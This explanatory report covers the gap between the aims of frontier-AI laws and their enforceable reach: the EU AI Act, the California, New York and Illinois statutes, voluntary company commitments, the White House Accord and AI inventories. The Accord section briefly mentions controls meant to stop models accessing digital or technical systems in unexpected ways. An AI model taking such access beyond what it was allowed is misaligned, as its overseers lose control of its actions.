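# The gap between AI governance intent and enforceable reach over frontier AI companies

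## How a rule reaches a company, and where it can fall short

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and company policies meant to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. For years most of it was voluntary. The European Union and a few US states now require the companies that train the most capable AI models to publish documents and report incidents, and can fine those that don't. But a law can be in force without changing a company's behaviour. It may not cover that company, or may cover it only once a product goes on sale, or the officials in charge may never find out what happened.

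*Governance intent* is what a government or company says it wants AI rules to achieve. Legislatures usually state it at the start of a law. Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) begins with the aim of improving how the EU's internal market works. The findings at the start of California's frontier AI law, printed in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), state an intent "to create more transparency". *Enforceable reach* is the set of companies and activities that an authority can in practice compel to change. It can be narrower than the authority's legal power, because an authority may have full legal power over a company and still have no way to learn what the company does with a model before release.

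A shortfall in reach also differs from a breach, in which a rule applies and the company breaks it. In a shortfall, the rule doesn't reach the company's conduct, so there may be nothing to punish. California's law can produce either one. It requires a large AI developer to publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. If the developer deploys the model without publishing a report, it is in breach and the state's attorney general can sue. But the law defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so a developer that keeps the model for its own engineers doesn't have to publish a report. More inspectors might help with breaches, but only a change in the law would make the rule cover this internal use.

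### The companies

A frontier company trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. There are few such companies because the work takes so much computing power, expertise and money, as the Washington research organisation CSIS explains in *Toward a Federal Framework*. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts are approximate because they rest on outside estimates. The state laws start at 10^26 operations and the EU's heaviest duties at 10^25. The rules are far more numerous than the models. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, counts nearly 1,200 AI bills in US states, covering all AI subjects, of which 150 have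 become law.

Most frontier companies have their headquarters in the United States or China, so the frontier companies the EU supervises are mostly foreign. France's Mistral AI, which signed the EU's code for frontier companies alongside American developers, is a partial exception. Illinois and New York face a milder version of the same difficulty, since several leading American developers are based in California.

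These companies also sell the same model in many countries and industries. A bank may use it to draft letters, a hospital to summarise notes and a software firm to write code. Each of these customers may already have its own regulator, but that regulator may have no authority over the model itself.

Frontier companies hold stronger models than they release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave only a small group of critical-infrastructure providers access to the model and committed $100 million to help them fix their systems, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. A law that starts to apply when a product reaches the public would have done little to regulate a model with such limited access.

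### Four laws and their vocabulary

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, takes effect in phases. Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises those companies, could only engage with them informally until 2 August 2026 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Since then, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

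The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the legal definitions of the Act's recurring terms. A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. A *provider* develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work. If a hospital buys a note-taking assistant that runs on an OpenAI model, the hospital is a deployer, the firm that made the assistant is the provider of a system, and OpenAI is the provider of the model. The Act's duties for frontier companies apply mainly to their role as model providers. These duties are heavier for models with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Providers of those models must evaluate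 them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how a company can meet these duties, and the European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed it.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while the country has no comprehensive federal framework.

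New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended version, which closely follows California's law, in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended version, adds a dedicated office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with that office and pay its running costs.

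Illinois came third, with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the other two laws in one respect, by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, a requirement that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights. Under the law itself, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework start on 1 January 2028.

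All three states define a *frontier model* the same way, as a broadly trained, general model whose training took more than a set amount of computing power. A *frontier developer* is whoever trains one, and a *large* frontier developer also has revenue above a set level. These laws have no equivalent of the EU's deployer, so a bank that only uses a frontier model has no duties under them.

### Six links

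For any of these laws to change what a frontier company does, six things have to be true at once.

1. **The law covers the company.** In the EU the company must be a provider. In the three states it must have trained a large enough model, and most of the demanding duties apply only if it also earns enough.

2. **The law covers the activity.** Many EU duties begin with *placing on the market*, the first time a company makes a model available in the EU, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in research or development before that point. The state laws tie their model reports to deployment. They do reach somewhat further inside the company, since large developers must send the state periodic summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

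3. **The authority can act across the border.** The EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters, as reported in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The engineers and the servers may still be in California. This is one reason why EU law provides for an *authorised representative*, a person or firm in the EU who holds a written mandate to deal with the Act's obligations on the provider's behalf.

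4. **Some authority is competent.** Competent here means legally in charge, and says nothing about skill. In California, companies send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can go to court for a penalty.

5. **The authority learns what happened.** Much of what it learns comes from the company itself, and definitions decide how much. All three state laws list theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as a critical safety incident, but only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A company that loses its weights to a thief who has so far hurt nobody need not report the theft under that heading.

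6. **The penalty changes conduct.** A fine has to matter to the company that pays it, and it has to exist. California requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report on a new model, yet the penalty clause names only large ones. Pressure can also work without a fine: the AI Office calls technical discussions with providers its first tool of choice.

A company can breach a rule once the first two links hold. If a later link fails, the company can break the law without consequences, and from outside this may look the same as compliance.

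Some arithmetic shows why a chain like this can be weak even when each part looks sound. Suppose each link holds 80% of the time, and that whether one holds has no bearing on the others. The chance that all six hold is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. Making one link perfect raises this only to 0.8^5, about 33%. And if one link never holds, the answer is zero whatever the other five are like, so a bigger fine does nothing about a model that the law leaves out.

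The 80% figure is invented for illustration. The reasoning goes back to Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, who studied a US federal agency's troubled projects in Oakland, California. According to the Contemporary Thinkers summary of their book, *Implementation*, they calculated that a programme's chance of success drops sharply as the number of required clearances grows, even under near-ideal conditions. The planning scholar Ernest Alexander re-examined the model in *Improbable Implementation* (1989) and found that its result depends on its assumptions, that its probabilities have no empirical basis and that it fits only one special kind of implementation.

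His objections apply here too. If the links are not independent, six links that each hold 80% of the time could all hold in anywhere from 0% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the failures fall in different cases or the same ones. Persistence also helps, since an authority with two independent tries at every link would raise each link's success rate to 96% and the whole chain's to about 78%. But more laws do not always mean more tries. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the three state laws look deliberately coordinated, and because they share a definition of a frontier model, a model with too little training compute to fall under California's law also falls outside the other two.

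### Failure or restraint

People who agree on the limits of these laws may disagree about why those limits exist. Some see them as failures that legislators should fix. Just Security argues that Anthropic alone decided to hold back its Mythos model, that no regulator could have forced it to, and that the next company may decide differently. The article adds that the EU Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify by how much, and that California and New York require disclosure but give no regulator the power to halt a release. On the day he signed the Illinois law, Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for leaving the job to the states and said many federal politicians were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported.

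The situation has changed somewhat since Just Security published that argument in April 2026. The EU's powers are now in force. In June, according to CSIS, the US government used an export control directive to block access by non-US citizens to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. So the government could restrict access to a frontier model using export control law, which exists for other purposes. That power is narrower than a general power to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

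Others see the gaps as restraint, and they can point to the laws themselves. California's legislators deliberately left out smaller companies behind the frontier, writing that they wanted to avoid burdening them but that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and more legislation might then be needed. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to US securities regulation because it requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public, not the state, to judge their models. CSIS attributes even the EU's vague wording on risk to a choice to stay flexible while the technology was young.

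New York's law supports both accounts. The version its legislature first passed required outside audits, but the final text does not. Hochul objected in her memorandum on the first version that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A careful legislator might give the same reason. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit duty as "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. A limit may be deliberate and still result in large part from the influence of the companies it favours. Illinois enacted an audit duty a few months later, over strong opposition from the technology industry, which suggests that the idea was at least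 workable enough to pass.

A deliberate limit can also become outdated. California's legislators seem to have expected this. Their law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It does not require the legislature to act on the advice.

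## How voluntary principles became binding rules

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first AI principles that governments had agreed on together. The principles included transparency, safety and accountability, but they placed no legal obligation on companies or on the governments that endorsed them.

Companies began making promises of their own four years later, after ChatGPT had made the technology famous. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the White House eight commitments, including to have outsiders try to make their models misbehave ("red-teaming"), to guard their model weights and to report publicly on what their models can do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple the following July. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments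 to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the companies intended the promises to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force. OpenAI was openly calling for a licensing system for powerful models at the time, according to CSIS.

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. Its training-compute threshold is still the reference point for most state bills. President Donald Trump later revoked the order but left the companies' commitments in place.

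At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies (20 by CSIS's count) promised to publish safety frameworks and to withhold any model whose risks they judged unacceptable. Twelve developers later published frameworks.

Binding rules followed quickly: the EU AI Act in 2024, California's SB 53 in 2025, and New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and all three state laws require the kind of safety framework that companies were already writing voluntarily.

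CSIS argues that the EU and American state texts developed together because the same few companies, researchers and campaigners worked on several of them at once. It doubts that the states copied the EU, although the EU legislated first. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported an earlier California bill and then chaired one of the Code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the Code and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned. The resemblance between these laws is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than if each legislature had reached the same answer independently.

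South Korea and China also have binding rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and puts safety duties on developers of very large models, but its maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Those measures don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China.

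### Four ways to make a promise enforceable

A company's promise has no legal force until some authority, or a business partner, can act on it. Four legal devices make this possible.

| Device | Who writes the standard | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that makes a company follow its own safety framework | The legislature lists the topics and the company writes the commitments | In California, the attorney general |
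| A code whose signature helps to show compliance | Independent experts, after comments from companies and others | The EU's AI Office, using its powers under the AI Act |
| Deception law | The company, through what it tells the public | In the US, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |
| Contract terms | The customer, or both parties together | The customer, by ending the contract or suing |

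SB 53 makes a company's own safety framework legally binding. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the developer decides that a model has a dangerous capability, and the developer must publish its answers and follow them. If a framework promises a particular biological-weapons test before every release, a company that skips the test breaks state law, even though the statute never mentions that test. A violation can cost up to $1 million, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains legally unclear what counts as one.

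The company also decides what goes into the next version of its framework. Under California's SB 53, a developer can weaken a commitment without anyone's permission, provided that it publishes the new text with a justification within thirty days of a material change. According to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), signatories of the EU Code must attach a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed and send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

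A company that signs and follows the EU's Code of Practice can use this as evidence that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Companies that don't sign have the same duties but must show compliance in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that when the Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool in August 2025, signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

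About 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it needs another way to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

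Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The US administration also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Act still binds Meta, but by refusing to sign, Meta gave up a ready-made way to prove compliance, and the AI Office has to judge whatever it offers instead.

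American consumer law prohibits businesses from misleading the public. If a company advertises that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities but doesn't, authorities can act on the false claim without an AI statute. SB 53 also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

Deception cases punish false claims, so a company can protect itself by claiming less. A developer that stays silent about its poor safety practices may be safer from such a case than one that describes good practices and sometimes falls short. Enforcement also depends on an agency choosing to act. In September 2026, Trump named the federal bodies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the list included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA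 but not the Federal Trade Commission.

A large customer can write its own rules into a purchase contract. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Under the order, a supplier that loses a contract for non-compliance must also pay to remove its model. Such terms can put pressure on a company that wants government business, but they protect only the buyer's interests, and a company that finds them too strict can decline the sale.

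### How far companies kept their voluntary promises

SB 53 and similar laws rely heavily on what companies write about themselves, so the record of the voluntary period helps show what these laws are likely to achieve.

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched the 16 signatories' own publications up to the end of 2024 for proof of each one. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

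The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes work out at 17%.)

These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security that kept the details private would score zero on security. The method could also be generous, as with watermarking, where the average was 92% partly because companies that make no audio or images received the points automatically. The White House had not set up a system to monitor the promises, so outsiders had little evidence beyond these disclosures.

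Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculate that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so missing science does not explain much of the shortfall.

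The findings on wording matter most for enforcement. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and a court would struggle to find that a company had broken a promise to consider something. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

The Seoul Commitment Tracker, a rougher measure run by a watchdog called the Midas Project, shows similar results. CSIS reports that it gave Anthropic a B– for keeping its Seoul promises and the other leading companies a C or worse.

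Companies can also change their promises after publishing them. Zhu collected the public versions of these frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure excludes the 173 commitments that companies added, so the frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall.

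Readers would have missed many of these changes. Zhu checked each one against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Where companies gave an account, they left out 30% of material changes and described another 34% only in general terms, for instance by saying that some requirements had become less prescriptive. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The company later replaced this with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

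Companies' accounts also failed to clearly identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the people who write changelogs may be more inclined to describe what is new.

AI models did much of the coding for this study, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Other models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had weakened, but less well on whether the company had properly announced the change. The 75% figure is therefore more reliable than the figures on disclosure. The study also found no improvement after SB 53 took effect, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law by.

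SB 53 requires companies to explain why they changed their frameworks, but not to list what changed. Zhu proposes that the law also require a list, which a company could provide by publishing a marked-up copy. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, but it did not for its largest one, which contained 86 material changes.

### What survived the legislatures

CSIS compared six state bills on frontier AI and found that the strictest failed, while more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

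California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Other bills lost their stricter parts before becoming law. SB 53 gained a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but lost it before the final vote. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk, but the final law contains no such ban.

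The resulting laws mostly require little of companies that already follow industry practice, as one would expect if this pattern is right. A developer that had a published framework before SB 53 could meet much of the law by continuing to publish and follow that framework. The law makes more difference to developers without a framework and to those that might otherwise have dropped theirs under commercial pressure.

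In the Seoul commitments, companies pledged to withhold models with unacceptable risks, but none of the three state laws makes this a general duty. SB 53 can still make such a pledge binding indirectly. If a company's framework says that it will pause in certain circumstances, the company must do so for as long as that statement remains in the framework.

Illinois fits the pattern less well because its legislature kept the outside audits. Still, an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can report that the company broke its commitments, but has no obvious basis for reporting that those commitments were too weak.

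The evidence for the pattern is also weaker than the number of bills suggests. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which the final version of SB 53 became a benchmark and later bills moved towards it. On that account, New York's amended law partly copies California's, so it adds little independent evidence about what legislatures will accept. The pattern is also weaker in Europe. The AI Act covers more models than any of the state laws and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. But EU legislators wrote the duties for frontier companies in broad terms and left the details to the Code.

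### Postponed and narrowed rules

The EU has since delayed some of its binding rules. In 2026 it adopted the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

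The delay did not apply to the duties of general-purpose model providers, so it mainly helps companies that build and use high-risk systems. A frontier company benefits when it builds such a system itself, or when a customer would have asked it for documents to comply. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the Omnibus also added a prohibition. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent.

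Colorado retreated further. In 2024 it passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. The legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026 and later narrowed the law. Like the delayed part of the AI Act, it covers how organisations use AI in decisions about people, and it has no special duties for frontier models.

The US federal government considered a binding rule in 2026 but chose a voluntary one. After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order to ensure that models with major security implications were "proven safe" before release. CSIS reports that the order Trump issued in June only invited companies to give the government early access to their models.

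### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, although official statements in December name xAI's parent company, SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that an executive order issued the same day directed agencies to use the term but left existing legal definitions unchanged.

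The one-page Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The Accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and two signatories, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

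The original text set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

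These dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues criticised as vague and impossible for the public to verify. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor is any good, because the published commitments set no date for finishing an audit and the minimum standards are internal.

The Accord's auditors should start work a year before Illinois's audit duty begins in January 2028, but the Accord has no penalty for a company that misses the December deadline. An attorney general could act only under another law, for example if the company had falsely told the public it had hired an auditor, or had written the commitment into the safety framework that California requires it to follow.

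## AI inventories and compliance frameworks

An AI inventory lists an organisation's AI systems and records the purpose, owner, supplier and risk of each. Auditors need this information before they can check the systems. A compliance framework is the wider set of procedures and records an organisation uses to show that it meets AI rules or standards, and it usually starts with an inventory. Several governments now require inventories or public registers of AI, but these affect the organisations that use AI more than the companies that develop frontier models.

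### Making an inventory

The first step is to find the AI systems in use. This can be hard because some appear in purchase contracts, but employees may have started using chatbots without approval ("shadow AI"). Bloomberg Government's *In-House Counsel Must Rethink AI Playbook Before Regulators Do* (2026), an opinion article by the head of a legal technology company, recommends cataloguing these tools from the start. Radkowski's *4 Trends in AI Governance for 2026* (2026) warns that an organisation can't comply with AI rules if it doesn't know which tools its employees use.

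The organisation then writes an entry for each use, because the same model can be harmless when it polishes press releases and risky when it summarises loan applications for credit staff. Each entry gets a risk class, which determines controls such as testing before launch or a way for people to appeal.

Staff at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must confirm or update each entry in the agency's AI inventory at least once a year and whenever a change makes it inaccurate, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

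The table shows typical fields, most of them from the form US federal agencies filled in for 2025. The entry on the right is invented.

| Field | What the organisation records | Example from a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The problem to solve and what the AI produces | Summaries of business loan applications |
| Owner | The responsible unit and a contact | Head of business lending |
| Supplier | The vendor's name, or "in-house" | A frontier company |
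| Stage | Planned, pilot, in use or retired | In use since March 2026 |
| Data | Training and test data, and any personal data | Applicants' accounts and tax returns |
| Affected people | Who could gain or lose, and how | Business owners who apply for loans |
| Risk class | High-impact or not | High-impact |
| Controls | Testing, monitoring, staff training, appeals | A loan officer reads the whole file before refusing a loan |
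| Review | When to check the entry again | Every year, and when the supplier changes the model |

### The US federal inventory

In December 2020, the first Trump administration ordered federal agencies to list their AI uses, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the details. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required every agency outside the Defense Department and the intelligence services to submit its inventory by 22 December 2025 and publish a version of it by 28 January 2026.

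Agencies must list AI they are planning, testing or using, and AI they have recently retired, whether they built or bought it. They can leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. They can also keep an entry off the public list if the law allows it, for example under a freedom of information exemption, but OMB doesn't let them withhold one to avoid embarrassment.

If an agency classes an AI use in its inventory as high-impact, it must follow minimum risk management practices, such as testing the system and assessing its likely effects. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the practices to these uses or stop them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

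GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that 56 agencies disclosed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, 105% more than in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a much smaller increase for the same inventory because the two articles start from different 2024 counts. GovExec used an early count of 1,757, which late submissions and updates later raised to 2,133. The increase from 2,133 to 3,611 is 69%.

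Some of this growth reflects a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began including research projects, its spokeswoman told FedScoop. Excluding NASA from both years, the increase falls to about 51%.

The inventory also gives little detail on some of the most common uses of frontier models. OMB lists twenty everyday uses, including writing first drafts, summarising reports and generating code, that an agency can report collectively unless they are high-impact. The agency only has to confirm that it has them, so the inventory may include less detail on a chatbot with 10,000 users than on a small pilot project. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini.

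### How complete the entries are

The IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025. The agency could keep 65 of them off the public list because they were sensitive or were exempt research projects. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% had no stated status or stage of development.

Staff cuts were partly to blame. The IRS suspended its quality reviews in early 2025, and officials told GAO that they would rather accept a partial entry than have none. This is reasonable for a short-staffed team, since even a name and a contact show that a system exists. But a partial entry may not be enough to decide which controls the system needs.

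Some entries were added years late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool that looks for possible insider threats, but the tool didn't appear in the inventory until June 2025. GAO also disagreed with IRS officials about what counts as one use. One entry covered an audit-selection model that three parts of the agency used for different purposes, and GAO thought each purpose needed its own entry. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much AI an organisation uses.

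AI from outside suppliers was especially easy to miss. ID.me verifies taxpayers' identities for the IRS, partly with biometric technology, and IRS officials said they hadn't known its service used AI. Criminal investigators had also left out several contracted tools that gather online information to build cases. The agency still had thousands of contracting documents to examine, and its procurement officials warned that a keyword search might not find everything, because contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology that produces it. These gaps matter for frontier AI because most organisations get frontier models from a supplier, sometimes inside another company's product.

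An earlier GAO review of the civilian agencies recommended that fifteen of them add required information to their AI inventories. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses. Six months later, the agency's inspector general found that the inventory had left out a pilot project for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to Bracken (2026), *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The inspector general considered the project high-impact, but the agency's managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

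Such disputes are likely because the high-impact label brings extra work. Agencies gave it to 12% of uses in 2025. They presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher who analysed the inventory, called that definition "extremely narrow". FedScoop also reports that some agencies removed the label from uses around the April deadline. Some of these changes may be honest corrections, but the public entries often give too little detail to tell.

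Entries can also disappear. FedScoop found that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image recognition service, was in the Justice Department's 2023 inventory but not in the 2024 one. Some agencies don't keep the identification numbers that would let readers follow an entry from year to year.

### Bank inventories and public registers

Bank supervisors have long encouraged banks to keep inventories of their models, because banks have used statistical models for decades to set prices and decide on loans. Elsewhere, governments have set up registers that companies file with directly.

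| Inventory or register | Who keeps it or files | What the public can see | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | Civilian agencies | Most entries, with sensitive ones removed | 3,611 for 2025 |
| Bank model inventories | Each bank, for itself and its supervisor | Nothing, as a rule | No public total |
| EU database of high-risk systems | Providers, and public bodies that use the systems | Most entries, but not those on policing, migration or border control | None due before December 2027 |
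| China's filings | Companies whose public services can influence opinion | The names of services and companies, with brief details | 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 |

Three US federal regulators revised their guidance on banks' models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes a model inventory as common industry practice. The guidance isn't enforceable, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The regulators can still act if a bank's poor management of its models leads it to break the law or behave unsafely. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

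It also leaves out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. So it doesn't cover the main products of frontier companies. The regulators described these technologies as new and fast-changing. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced plans to ask for information about how banks use them. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) sees the omission as a limitation because these systems pose risks beyond those of traditional models.

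The OCC partly filled the gap in November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess banks' AI. It covers sixteen areas, including suppliers, testing and documentation, and applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. But it doesn't set supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

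In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that examiners had already begun to ask about AI during routine bank examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank may therefore find it hard to get through an examination without an AI inventory, even though the federal guidance doesn't require one.

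The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. From 1 May 2027, Canada's banking supervisor will expect banks and insurers to keep a model inventory that includes AI. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank consulted on guidelines under which financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, including generative AI. The US guidance, by contrast, leaves the newest kinds of AI for later.

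Providers must register high-risk AI systems in an EU database, and public bodies that use those systems must register too, but private companies that only use them don't have to. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, so there isn't yet a full register to audit. A frontier company will have to register any high-risk system it sells, but not a general-purpose model just because other companies build high-risk systems with it.

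China's register covers developers more directly, because a company that offers the public its own chatbot may have to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The authorities learn more than the public, who see only brief details of each service. But a model kept inside the company can go unregistered.

### Standards and certificates

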